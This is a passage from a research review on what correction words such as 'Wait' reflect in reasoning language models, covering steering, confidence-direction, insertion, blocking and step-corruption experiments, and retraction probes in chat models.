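One plausible trigger is a mistake in the text. In an informal weekend project on a 7-billion-parameter R1 model, a researcher cut solutions to mathematics problems about halfway through and changed the last number before the cut. The researcher then took the difference between the mean layer 20 activations for the original and altered versions as a possible direction for errors.

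Holding this direction at a high value made the model correct itself when it had made no mistake, while holding it at a low value made it leave real mistakes uncorrected. The direction became active as soon as the wrong number appeared, before the model could write "Wait". Some of its influence on correction words was direct, but most passed through later layers, so it doesn't seem to be just a feature for writing the word.

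The direction was also active at some of the model's own mistakes that it never corrected in the text, and one of these had the strongest activation in the sample. So a model may detect an error without writing a correction marker, and the absence of "Wait" is weak evidence that it detected none.

These results are preliminary. The researcher made about 49,000 pairs of texts and kept the 21,000 in which the altered number made correction words much more likely. The direction therefore describes errors that the model was already likely to correct, and the researcher did not systematically count how often the direction misses errors or responds to correct steps.

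Kou and colleagues inserted arithmetic errors into OLMo-3's solutions, and their results suggest that a model can learn to write "wait" in response to an error before any reinforcement learning. The base model wrote "wait" after 47.1 percent of the solution openings that contained an error and 19.9 percent of those that did not. It could have learned from the written-out reasoning in its mid-training data both to detect errors and to use the word.

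### Whether the current approach is working

A model might also backtrack because its approach seems unlikely to succeed, even if no single step is wrong. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for an internal estimate of success in Qwen3-8B. They derived it from a guessing game in which the player has to work out a hidden rule, rather than from reasoning traces.

In each game, the player receives a paragraph and tries to rewrite it to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash". The reply is +1 if the new version satisfies the rule and −1 if it doesn't. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 games, with 50 different rules, in which the player guesses wrongly at first and discovers the rule at a randomly chosen point. They then ran Qwen3-8B on the finished games and recorded its activations.

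The direction comes from the first paragraph after the discovery. Suppose the rule is to include a dash, and the player writes, "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." Success is uncertain before the dash and assured after it. The researchers averaged the activations over the words after the dash, subtracted the average over the words before it, and then averaged the result over all games:

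$$v=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\left(\frac{1}{|T_c^{\text{after}}|}\sum_{t\in T_c^{\text{after}}}h_t-\frac{1}{|T_c^{\text{before}}|}\sum_{t\in T_c^{\text{before}}}h_t\right)$$

Here $C$ is the set of games, and the two sets $T_c$ contain the tokens before and after the token that satisfies the rule. The researchers call $v$ the value axis, after the value function in reinforcement learning, which estimates future reward from the current state.

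For 25 rules not used to build the axis, tokens from after the rule was satisfied scored higher on the axis than tokens from before it in more than 95 percent of randomly chosen pairs. But the "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph, so the axis may partly encode position, which this test would not detect.

The words the axis promotes are also inconclusive. Jiang and colleagues describe many of the top 30 tokens as positive encouragement, such as the Chinese for "bonus points", but the two highest were the Chinese for "other issues" and "omission".

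The evidence from mathematics is better. The researchers generated ten solutions to each of 455 AIME problems and counted a solution as backtracking if it contained any phrase from a list including "Wait", "Actually", "Hmm" and "I made a mistake". By this measure, 1,584 of the 4,550 solutions backtracked. These solutions had lower readings on the axis than the others, even when compared at the same distance from the start of the text. The reading also dropped sharply just before the backtracking phrase.

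As expected, steering the activations towards high value reduced the share of solutions with a backtracking phrase, and steering them towards low value increased it. Steering also changed how often the model answered "yes" when asked whether its solution would be correct. The effect reversed when the researchers asked whether the solution would be incorrect, so steering wasn't just making "yes" more likely.

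Low estimated value therefore seems to be one cause of correction markers, at least in Qwen3-8B, the only model in which Jiang and colleagues studied the link to backtracking. The solutions they studied may not be typical of the model's long reasoning. Nearly two-thirds contained no phrase from the list, whereas Kou and colleagues counted almost four instances of "wait" per 1,000 tokens in its reasoning on MATH-500.

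The estimate can also respond to things unrelated to correctness. Jiang and colleagues trained copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "keyboard", which raised the reading on that word. When they told these copies to use their preferred words in function and variable names, the copies wrote code with fewer explanatory comments, as a model steered towards high value does. The researchers didn't count correction markers in this experiment, but if the same estimate controls those markers, an irrelevant preference could make a model backtrack less.

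*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* found a similar link without starting from correction words. It derives directions for reward and punishment from models trained in mazes. Steering along the punishment direction produced uncertainty, refusals and "pathological backtracking" even in models without the maze training, so the training did not create the link between the direction and these behaviors.

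### Stated confidence and the decision to stop

After proposing an answer, a model can stop or continue. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in three 32-billion-parameter models: Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek's R1-32B. They used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge, and had a language model find every sentence that proposed an answer at which the reasoning could have ended.

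In 84 to 89 percent of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer about five to nine times on average before stopping. Whatever caused the "Wait"s between those proposals, they didn't lead the model to propose a different answer, though its confidence may have changed.

When a model proposed an answer in the middle of a trace, the next word was a backtracking word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" at least half of the time, compared with only about 2 percent of the time after the final proposal. The lower figure isn't surprising, because a model that writes "Wait" usually goes on to propose an answer again, so the earlier proposal is no longer the final one.

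The researchers wanted to know whether confidence explains the difference. After each proposal, they added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and read the probability of each digit. The stated confidence is the average digit, weighted by these probabilities:

$$\text{confidence}=\sum_{k=0}^{9}k\,P(k)$$

This confidence value was only weakly related to whether the model stopped. The rank correlation was 0.15 across all proposals and 0.22 within individual traces. The highest possible correlations were about 0.59 and 0.57, rather than 1, because stopping is a yes-or-no outcome that happens once per trace, while confidence takes many values. The observed correlations were still weak relative to these maximums, at roughly a quarter and two-fifths of them. The entropy of the proposal sentence had no significant relationship with stopping.

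Cheng and colleagues then looked for a stronger signal in the activations. They split the proposals at the median stated confidence and subtracted the low group's average activation from the high group's. They took these activations at the end of the added confidence question rather than at the proposal itself. For comparison, they built a commitment direction by subtracting the average activation at mid-trace proposals from the average at final proposals.

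They added each direction at the last token of a proposal and measured the probability that the next token would be a backtracking word. They also added it at the end of the confidence question and measured the answer. The table shows the total difference between steering down and steering up for the best version of each direction.

| Model | Backtracking word, confidence direction | Backtracking word, commitment direction | Stated confidence (0–9), confidence direction | Stated confidence (0–9), commitment direction |
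|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 58.5 points | 55.6 points | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 64.5 points | 64.1 points | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| R1-32B | 74.4 points | 81.4 points | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction controlled the backtracking word about as well as the commitment direction, which was built from the choice to stop or continue. But the commitment direction barely changed stated confidence. The difference is clearest when steering down, because many proposals already have a stated confidence near 9, which can't rise much further. The confidence direction lowered stated confidence by 3.3 to 5.2, and the commitment direction lowered it by 0.3 to 0.6.

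A natural explanation is that confidence comes before word choice in the causal chain. Lowering confidence would therefore affect the next word and everything else that depends on confidence, while changing the word's probability directly would leave confidence unchanged.

The words decoded from the directions fit this account. In Olmo 3, the confidence direction ran from "flawless" and "perfected" to "questionable", and the commitment direction ran from "However" and "But" to the tag that closes the reasoning. The two directions were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028.

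### Confidence without steering

Steering shows that confidence can change which word the model writes, but not that it usually does. Cheng and colleagues therefore measured how strongly the confidence direction was present in unaltered activations at each proposal. Backtracking words were less probable when the direction was stronger, with correlations between −0.46 and −0.68 in the three models.

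In Olmo 3 and Qwen 3, the reading also correlated with whether the model stopped, at 0.49 and 0.64. Stated confidence correlated more weakly on the same proposals, at 0.33 and 0.26. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, stated confidence had almost no correlation with stopping, but the internal reading was still correlated with it. So a model's activations can predict what it does next better than its stated confidence does. Half the proposals in this sample were final ones, far more than in ordinary traces, so these figures can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.15.

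R1-32B differed from Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 in that its reading correlated with the probability of a backtracking word but not with whether it stopped. Those two models were trained with reinforcement learning, whereas R1-32B learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces. Cheng and colleagues suggest testing whether reinforcement learning strengthens the link between confidence and stopping.

A model can also stop for reasons other than confidence. In some traces, the model ended by saying that it had spent a lot of time on the problem and would go with its current answer, without expressing confidence in it.

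Cheng and colleagues took mid-trace proposals that the model had followed with a backtracking word, and steered the model towards high confidence at the last token of each proposal. This reduced the probability of a backtracking word by 48 to 71 percentage points, but the share of continuations that ended the reasoning within 128 tokens rose by only 10 to 26 points. The model must often have continued reasoning with some other word.

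Changing the proposal's text affected the next word less than changing the activations did. When the researchers replaced the proposal with a confidently worded one, the probability of a backtracking word hardly changed in Olmo 3 and Qwen 3, and fell by about 6 points in R1-32B. Whether the model writes "Wait" evidently depends on more than how confident the last sentence sounds.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) conclude that a model's confidence influences whether it answers a question or abstains. This agrees with the steering results, although abstaining is not the same as backtracking.

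All these experiments concern how favourably a model assesses an error, an approach or an answer. None tracks the probability the model assigns to a specific option before and after the marker. They support the claim that an internal assessment can cause a model to write "Wait", but not the narrower claim that a change in belief does. A model could write "Wait" because its confidence is low, without having revised any belief.

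### Backtracking that leaves accuracy unchanged

*Backtracking is Decorative*, a workshop paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that backtracking mostly doesn't improve the answer, although one might expect it to if "Wait" depends on an assessment of the work so far. The paper finds that the decision to change course precedes the word that marks it. Removing the internal signal behind that decision cut the rate of backtracking roughly in half, but the model reached the right answer as often as before. This held for several model families, in mathematics and elsewhere.

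The paper also maps the process in detail in one model and divides it into four parts. A gate combines the outputs of a sensor and an evaluator, which tracks whether the reasoning is correct, and an actuator then produces the word. The base model already has the sensor, evaluator and actuator, and reinforcement learning adds the gate.

This account would explain the puzzle in Ward and colleagues' results. If their direction acts on something like the evaluator, adding it would trigger correction words in the reasoning model and do nothing in the base model, which lacks the connection between the evaluator and those words. But their reasoning model learned from written traces without reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning can't be the only way to acquire that connection.

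The gate is spread across many directions. Interventions reproduced it only when they changed many directions at once, not just a few. The experiments that controlled backtracking with a single vector are consistent with this because they didn't have to recreate the gate. Changing one input to a working gate would be enough to change how often it opens.

The confidence results and the "decorative" result are also compatible, because a word can depend on an internal assessment without improving the answer. In an invented example, a model first answers 80 of 100 problems correctly. Its internal confidence is low for 40 of the 100, including 15 of the 20 it got wrong, and it writes "Wait" after those 40 answers. Its checks then correct one wrong answer and make one right answer wrong, so the total stays at 80.

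Accuracy is 80 percent with or without the checks, so the backtracking doesn't improve it on average. Only two of the 40 "Wait"s led to a different answer. But answers followed by "Wait" were more likely to be wrong at first, at 38 percent compared with 8 percent for the others. Raising the model's internal confidence would also make the word disappear, as in the steering experiments.

In real traces, as in this example, rechecking a proposed answer probably makes little difference to accuracy if the model proposes more than one answer in only 11 to 16 percent of traces. Many of the changes may also be from one wrong answer to another. But backtracking before the first proposal can determine which answer the model reaches.

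Calling all backtracking "decorative" may still be too strong. Removing the signal left about half of the backtracking in place, and that half could include the corrections that matter. The average could also have stayed the same because backtracking helped in some cases and hurt in an equal number. A model might also do the same check without writing a correction word.

Some steering evidence suggests that doubt is useful at certain points. When Cheng and colleagues raised confidence slightly from the start of each trace, the traces shortened by 8 to 20 percent, and average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. Olmo 3's accuracy on the AIME 2026 competition fell from 80.8 to 75.8 percent. If the researchers ran four attempts at each of the 30 problems, as they did elsewhere, the drop is only about six correct answers.

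When they waited 5,000 tokens before steering, average accuracy stayed within a point of normal, but steering also shortened the traces less. They suggest that false confidence does more damage early in a trace because early steps strongly influence the rest. Much of the doubt after a first answer may be unnecessary, even if doubt is needed while searching for that answer.

*From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that strengthening a self-reflection direction improved accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, while suppressing it reduced computation. The accuracy gain is hard to reconcile with the idea that reflection is always decorative. However, adding reflection could help a model that reflects little, even if removing some from one that reflects a lot does not lower its accuracy.

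A change in accuracy after steering is difficult to interpret in any case, because a difference-in-means direction can mix reflection with ordinary reasoning. *Reflection Steering* (2026) reduces this problem by estimating a direction $g$ for general reasoning and subtracting the part of the reflection direction $d$ that lies along it:

$$d_{\perp}=d-\frac{d\cdot g}{g\cdot g}\,g$$

The paper says that this removes one measured source of overlap and doesn't fully separate reflection from reasoning.

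Training can remove the word without an added vector. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that opened with "Wait". The model then wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. Next, they applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. After 400 steps, "wait" did not appear in a sample of more than three million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0 to 77.6 percent.

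The training had a length limit that could have penalized long traces, but "Wait" also disappeared in a control run with a much higher limit. The "Wait"s were not useful to this model, but it had learned them from a few hundred examples into which the researchers had inserted the word. They may therefore never have been connected to an internal assessment, as steering shows they are in larger reasoning models.

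## What happens when correction words are added, removed or corrupted

Steering experiments show that a model's internal assessment can lead it to write "Wait". Writing the word may also change the model's belief. To test this, researchers insert correction words, block them or corrupt the steps around them, and then compare the answers.

### How a word can change a belief

Once a model has written "Wait", the word is part of the input for every later token. In training text, an objection or a check often follows "Wait", so the model becomes more likely to write one. If the check reveals an error, the answer can change.

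Chance alone can start this process. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 0.3 probability of writing "Wait" next, and that it reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time if it writes the word and 50 percent if it doesn't. Before sampling, the probability of a right answer is $0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.5=0.59$. If the model samples "Wait", the probability rises to 0.80, although the model has detected nothing new. If researchers force an answer right after the word, it might not change, because the model hasn't done the check yet. The word's measured effect therefore depends on whether researchers measure it immediately or after the model continues. The insertion experiments measure it after the model continues.

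### Adding "Wait" when a model tries to stop

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Whenever the resulting model, s1-32B, was about to end its reasoning, they could block the closing marker and append "Wait" instead. In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry". After the added "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and found three.

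With repeated insertions, accuracy on the 30 AIME 2024 problems rose from 50 to 57 percent, a gain of two problems. The gains levelled off by the sixth insertion, and preventing the model from ending its reasoning too many times could send it into repetitive loops. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that s1's performance rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth. It attributes most of the published link between longer reasoning and higher accuracy to the other half of the method, cutting traces short.

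Muennighoff and colleagues also compared different words, forcing the model to continue twice each time:

| What the researchers added | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the model could stop | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing, but the model had to continue | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
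| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

The second row separates the effect of the word from the effect of the extra reasoning. Forced continuation without a word lowered accuracy on two benchmarks, and adding "Wait" recovered the loss. With "Wait", the model solved 14 more of the 500 MATH problems and nine more of the 198 GPQA questions than it did with no word. But "Hmm" did just as well on both, and "Wait" led on AIME by only one problem. The results suggest that a hesitation word affects what the model does next, but they don't show that "Wait" is special.

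### Errors that a model corrects only after "Wait"

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) found much larger effects in 14 models without reasoning training. Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, as though the model had written it. In the second case, the model continued from the error. When its reply to "What is 1 + 1?" began with "The answer is 3", a model might stop there. When the same sentence was in the user's message, it explained that the answer was 2.

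Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's own reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

A value of 0 means the model does equally well in both cases, and 1 means it never recovers from the error in its own reply. The average was 0.645. Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced this average by 89.3 percent without further training. The table gives average accuracy on the three sets of questions.

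| Condition | Trivial questions | School word problems | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Error in the model's reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| The same, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| The same, followed by "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| The same, followed by "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |

Adding the word "Wait" sometimes worked nearly as well as reasoning training. After its planted errors, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 56.7 percent without the word and 90.2 percent with it. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 90.8 percent without it.

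Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The median example in ordinary fine-tuning datasets contains no correction markers, while the medians in two datasets of reasoning traces are 30 and 170. Models without reasoning training therefore seldom write "Wait" after their own errors, but they may have learned from earlier training that re-evaluation follows the word.

"Wait" doesn't seem to work by making the model treat its own reply as someone else's. Tsui computed a direction in the activations that separates errors in the model's reply from errors in the user's message. Steering along this direction also made models correct themselves more often, but "Wait" hardly moved the activations that way. In the two models tested, it moved them on average by the equivalent of a steering strength of 0.09 or less, while the steering experiments used strengths of 1 to 5.

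These experiments show that a correction word can change an answer. It is less certain that the word changed a belief, because the model never chose the planted answer. A model that can add one and one presumably didn't believe that the sum was 3, so "Wait" may have let it express what it had already computed. Forcing the model to answer just before the word would help distinguish these cases. Every reply in the test also contained an error, so the test can't show how many correct answers the word would overturn. The size of the blind spot also depends on the planted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as the user's errors, the models fixed only 4 to 11 percent.

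"But" and "However" also introduce an objection, so they aren't neutral comparisons for "Wait". A neutral word such as "Next" in the same place would show how much of the improvement comes from the meaning of "Wait" and how much from making the model continue.

### Large gains and losses from the same word

Tracking individual problems shows how uneven the effect can be. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) had a model answer AIME 2025 problems in rounds. After each answer, they reopened its reasoning with "Wait", let it write up to 100 or 1,000 tokens, and asked for a new answer. They sampled 20 answers per round to estimate the pass rate, the probability that the model would answer correctly from that point.

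On some problems, the pass rate rose from below 0.05 to near 1.0 within a few rounds. On others it stayed the same or fell. A starting rate below 0.05 means no correct answers in 20 attempts, which is quite possible even when the true rate is 10 percent, but sampling error can't explain a rise to near 1.0. These changes count as belief shifts when belief is measured by having the model finish many times from a given point. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the cause is "Wait" together with the reasoning after it, and they didn't run the same rounds with a neutral word.

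Their theory offers a reason for the mixed results. It treats a trace as a path through possible steps, in which each reflection marks one step as wrong. If the model has marked step $a$ after the partial solution $h$ a total of $n(h,a)$ times, the logit for taking that step again becomes

$$\ell(a\mid h)=\ell_0(a\mid h)-\eta\,n(h,a)$$

where $\ell_0$ is the original logit and $\eta$ sets how strongly the model reacts. Suppose that a problem has two possible first steps, and the model initially gives the wrong one 90 percent and the right one 10 percent. With $\eta=2$, marking the wrong step once multiplies its weight by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135. The right step rises to 45 percent, and after a second mark to 86 percent. If the model instead marks step nine of a solution that went wrong at step one, it will rewrite the ending and still be wrong. If it marks a correct step, it becomes less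 likely to take that step again.

On this account, an added "Wait" is useful when the model can find the earliest mistake. The idealized update rule assumes that a model never resumes from a step it has rejected, but real models can write that a step is wrong and then continue as if it were right. Wolf and colleagues found loops of this kind in 83 percent of the failed AIME traces of a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model when it always chose the most probable token, and in 48 percent when it sampled. For a 14-billion-parameter version, the figures were 44 and 28 percent.

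### Blocking the words

Deletion experiments remove markers that a model would have written by itself, and some of these are clearly unnecessary. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) examines one trace with 17 instances of "Wait". The first two led to useful corrections, but the twelfth reopened a settled question and added about 700 useless tokens.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, stopped models from writing words like "wait". At every step, they set the logits of the blocked tokens to a large negative value, so the model had to choose a different token. They ran each problem five times.

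| Model and test | Accuracy, normal → blocked | Average tokens, normal → blocked |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | 73.3% → 71.3% | 14,142 → 11,907 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7% → 68.0% | 15,240 → 10,548 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, AIME 2024 | 70.0% → 69.3% | 15,161 → 11,185 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, AIME 2025 | 59.3% → 62.7% | 16,257 → 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 81.3% → 83.3% | 12,720 → 10,732 |
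| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7% → 64.4% | 14,987 → 12,930 |

The traces became 14 to 31 percent shorter, and accuracy rose or fell by no more than about three points, which is at most five answers out of the 150 attempts in each cell. These models evidently don't need correction words to solve competition problems.

Models may still need the checks that correction words often introduce. In one solution with the words blocked, Qwen3-32B found and discarded an invalid root, then tested its answer in both original equations. Its solution without blocking repeated essentially the same algebra five times. Blocking a word makes a check less likely, but a model can also start one with "Substituting back". The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against the need for self-checking than against the need for the words.

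Besides "wait" and "hmm", the blocked list includes words that aren't specific to correction, such as "but", "maybe", "check", "another", "now" and "any", so the results don't show what "wait" contributed on its own.

Other models lost more. Three smaller Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, dropped by over 12 points on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues note that these models were trained to imitate a larger model's traces, while Qwen3-32B was trained with reinforcement learning. They suggest that models trained by imitation depend on correction words to structure their reasoning, but their smaller size would explain the drop equally well. On EMMA-mini, a test of reasoning about images, Kimi-VL fell from 34.8 to 27.5 percent while its traces became 60 percent shorter.

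Blocking correction words has an advantage over inserting them for testing causation, because it acts exactly where the model would have used them. The small average changes in the large models suggest that most of their markers don't determine the answer, although gains and losses on individual problems may cancel out.

### The True-Thinking Score

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measure the effect of individual steps by corrupting one sentence at a time and checking whether the model's confidence changes. Let $y^*$ be the model's answer after its complete trace, $s$ the sentence under test, and $C$ everything before it. They force an answer immediately after $s$ and read the probability of $y^*$. To create the corrupted versions $s'$ and $C'$, they add random amounts from −3 to 3 to the numbers in the text.

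The necessity term is the confidence lost when only the tested step is corrupted:

$$N(s)=P(y^*\mid C,s)-P(y^*\mid C,s')$$

The sufficiency term is the confidence that the intact step restores when everything before it is corrupted:

$$S(s)=P(y^*\mid C',s)-P(y^*\mid C',s')$$

The True-Thinking Score, or TTS, averages their sizes:

$$\mathrm{TTS}(s)=\tfrac12\big(|N(s)|+|S(s)|\big)$$

Because the score uses absolute values, a harmful step can score as highly as a helpful one. Zhao and colleagues call steps with almost no effect "decorative" and count them using a cutoff of 0.005.

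In an invented example, a shop has 12 boxes of five pens and sells four pens. The model writes "12 × 5 = 60", then "60 − 4 = 56", then "Wait, let me check: 60 − 4 is 56." The table gives the model's confidence in 56 for each combination.

| Tested step | Earlier text intact: step intact / corrupted | Earlier text corrupted: step intact / corrupted | N | S | TTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "60 − 4 = 56" | 0.98 / 0.70 | 0.80 / 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
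| "Wait, let me check: 60 − 4 is 56" | 0.990 / 0.988 | 0.052 / 0.048 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

The subtraction strongly affects the answer, but the check does not, even when the check is right and the earlier text is wrong. When the earlier numbers are corrupted to give 58, the model still answers 58 after a correct check.

On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60 percent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35 percent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. These low-scoring steps included some checks, but most were intermediate calculations, so the percentages don't estimate how many "Wait"s are decorative. High scores were rare in a 7-billion-parameter R1 model on AIME problems, where only 6.4 percent of steps exceeded 0.3.

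In one low-scoring check, a model that had found the side of an octagon to be 4.14 inches wrote "Wait, but let me compute" and worked out the same expression to more decimal places. The result again rounded to 4.14, and every step of the check scored below 0.005. In a trigonometry problem, corrupting a checking step written by Nemotron3-Nano changed the model's confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion.

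Zhao and colleagues also collected cases like the pen example, in which a correct check followed corrupted steps and the model still answered wrongly. They built a steering direction from the difference between high-scoring and zero-scoring steps, and added it to the tokens of the ignored check. At the best layer, this recovered the right answer in about 51 percent of cases, so the check evidently contained information the model could have used. But some of the recovery may come from disturbing the activations. In a related test, adding random vectors of the same size corrected 21 to 77 percent of wrong answers, depending on the model and benchmark.

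Low-scoring steps seem to be mostly expendable. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps. After they trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 traces shortened this way, its average trace on MATH fell from 732 to 488 tokens, while its accuracy stayed at 88 percent.

### What a low score leaves open

The score's main weakness for correction markers is its timing, because Zhao and colleagues read the answer immediately after the tested sentence. Suppose a model writes "Wait, is that right?", finds an error two sentences later and changes its answer. The question could score close to zero because the belief had not yet changed when they took the reading, and the change would be attributed to the later sentences. A marker that works by prompting a search can therefore look decorative.

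Corrupting numbers is also an awkward way to test sentences like "Wait, is that right?" They contain no numbers, so the method deletes them instead. The researchers worked mainly on mathematics, where changing a digit clearly breaks a step. For a set of common-sense questions, they had GPT-5 rewrite the steps, and again found many low scores and few high ones.

A step can also be redundant without being insincere. The octagon check confirmed an answer that was already right, so it had nothing to change. Ignoring a corrupted check isn't a fault either. If a model has solved a problem correctly and then reads "60 − 4 is 58", it should keep 56. A failure is more telling when the model follows wrong earlier steps despite a correct check. But researchers altered the text in these cases too, so the failures show what a model can ignore, not how often it ignores its own checks.

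High scores can also mislead. A step that states the answer may score highly because the model copies it, whether or not the model follows the reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes tests that placed a conflicting answer at the end of otherwise sound reasoning on school word problems. The model gave that wrong answer 39 percent of the time. In a smaller sample of 100, it did so 32 times, and never when a neutral sentence replaced the conflicting answer.

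Deleting text also poses a problem because it changes the shape of a trace as well as its content. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that decide whether to intervene or abstain. Cutting their reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more of them. Compared with the filler, the content had a modest but reliable effect. Without this control, the deletion test would have exaggerated how much the models relied on what they wrote.

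### From inserted markers to spontaneous ones

If the preceding text is identical, a model continues in the same way whether it generated "Wait" itself or a researcher inserted it. Inserting the word can therefore measure its effect at that point exactly.

Researchers usually insert "Wait" where the model would rarely write it. Muennighoff and colleagues added it when the model was about to stop, and Tsui added it in models that seldom use it. Spontaneous markers tend to appear when the model's internal confidence is low, and a check at those points may be more or less productive than one at an inserted marker. Wolf and colleagues measured pass rates at successive spontaneous "Wait"s in the successful traces of a small R1 model. Most of the changes between markers were small, some were negative, and a few were large gains. The text between markers contributed to all of these changes.

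Inserting a correction word such as "Wait" can't establish whether the word reflects a belief revision when the model writes it on its own, because that depends on what caused the model to write it. An inserted "Wait" can shift the model's belief even though no change in the model produced the word. Similarly, people may leave a building when someone presses a smoke alarm's test button, which shows that they respond to the sound but not that the alarm can detect smoke.

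A better test would start from the markers a model writes by itself. At each one, a researcher could replace "Wait" with a neutral word, let the model finish many times from both versions, and calculate

$$\Delta(y)=P(y\mid c,\text{"Wait"})-P(y\mid c,\text{neutral word})$$

for each answer $y$, where $c$ is the text before the marker. A large $\Delta$ would mean that the word itself helped to change the answer. If $\Delta$ were close to zero, the word could still be a report of a shift that had already happened, which only belief readings from before the marker could reveal.

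## Retractions and concessions in ordinary answers

Most people who use chatbots read answers rather than reasoning traces. In an answer, a model can signal a change of mind by retracting something it has just written, with a phrase such as "is not the correct answer", or by conceding to a user who objects, with "You're right" or an apology.

### Wrong answers that a model can refute

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) studies retraction in chat models without reasoning training. It defines retraction as a model's immediate, unprompted acknowledgement that its answer is wrong or doesn't meet the user's request, whether or not the model supplies a better answer.

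The researchers needed wrong answers that the model had enough information to reject. They asked it, for example, to name a politician born in New York City. If it answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked separately where Clinton was born, and kept the case if the reply contradicted the first answer. They then gave the model the original question again, with "Hillary Clinton" as the start of its reply, and let it continue. They did the same with correct answers, and with a second set of questions that asked for a child of a named person.

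Another language model judged whether each continuation retracted the answer, and it agreed with people in 77 of 80 cases. It was instructed to also count remarks that only expose a conflict. For example, a model that names Guus Hiddink as a football manager born in Sydney and then adds that he was born in Melbourne has retracted its answer without using a correction marker.

In the table, recall is the share of wrong answers that the model retracted, and precision is the share of retracted answers that were wrong.

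| Model | Birthplace questions, precision / recall | Children of named people, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 90% / 26% | 77% / 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% / 11% | 97% / 3% |
| OLMo 2-7B | 99% / 13% | 88% / 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 91% / 53% | not reported |

Half of the answers to the birthplace questions were wrong. The percentages imply that Llama 3.1-8B retracted 155 of 601 wrong answers and 17 of 601 correct ones, while OLMo 2 retracted 83 wrong answers and one correct one. A retraction was therefore good evidence that an answer was wrong, but the lack of one was very weak evidence that it was correct.

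The high precision in the last column is less impressive for Qwen and OLMo. More than 80 percent of the answers in their test sets were wrong, so even random retractions would have had a precision above 80 percent. The larger Llama model, which Yang and Jia added in a revision of the paper, retracted twice as many of its errors as the smaller one but still missed nearly half.

### A probe that predicts retraction better than truth

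When a model doesn't retract a known error, it might represent the answer as correct at that moment, or it might represent it as wrong without saying so. To find out which, Yang and Jia trained linear probes on 2,400 answers, half of them correct, to trivia and science questions. The probes used the model's activations just after an answer to predict whether it was right. The training data contained no retractions.

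When the researchers applied the probes to the models' own answers, the probes were poor at separating correct answers from wrong ones but much better at predicting retractions. Yang and Jia conclude that a model retracts an answer when it internally believes the answer is wrong, and that this momentary belief often conflicts with what the model can say in a separate conversation.

Uncertainty barely predicted retraction. In Llama 3.1-8B, the average entropy of the answer's tokens was higher for a retracted answer than for an unretracted one in only 52 percent of pairs, and disagreement among five sampled answers was a slightly better predictor. Questions with many correct answers may explain the apparent conflict with evidence from reasoning traces, where correction markers are more common when confidence is low. Many politicians were born in New York City, for example, so a model asked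 to name one could have high entropy across several names even if it classifies them all as correct.

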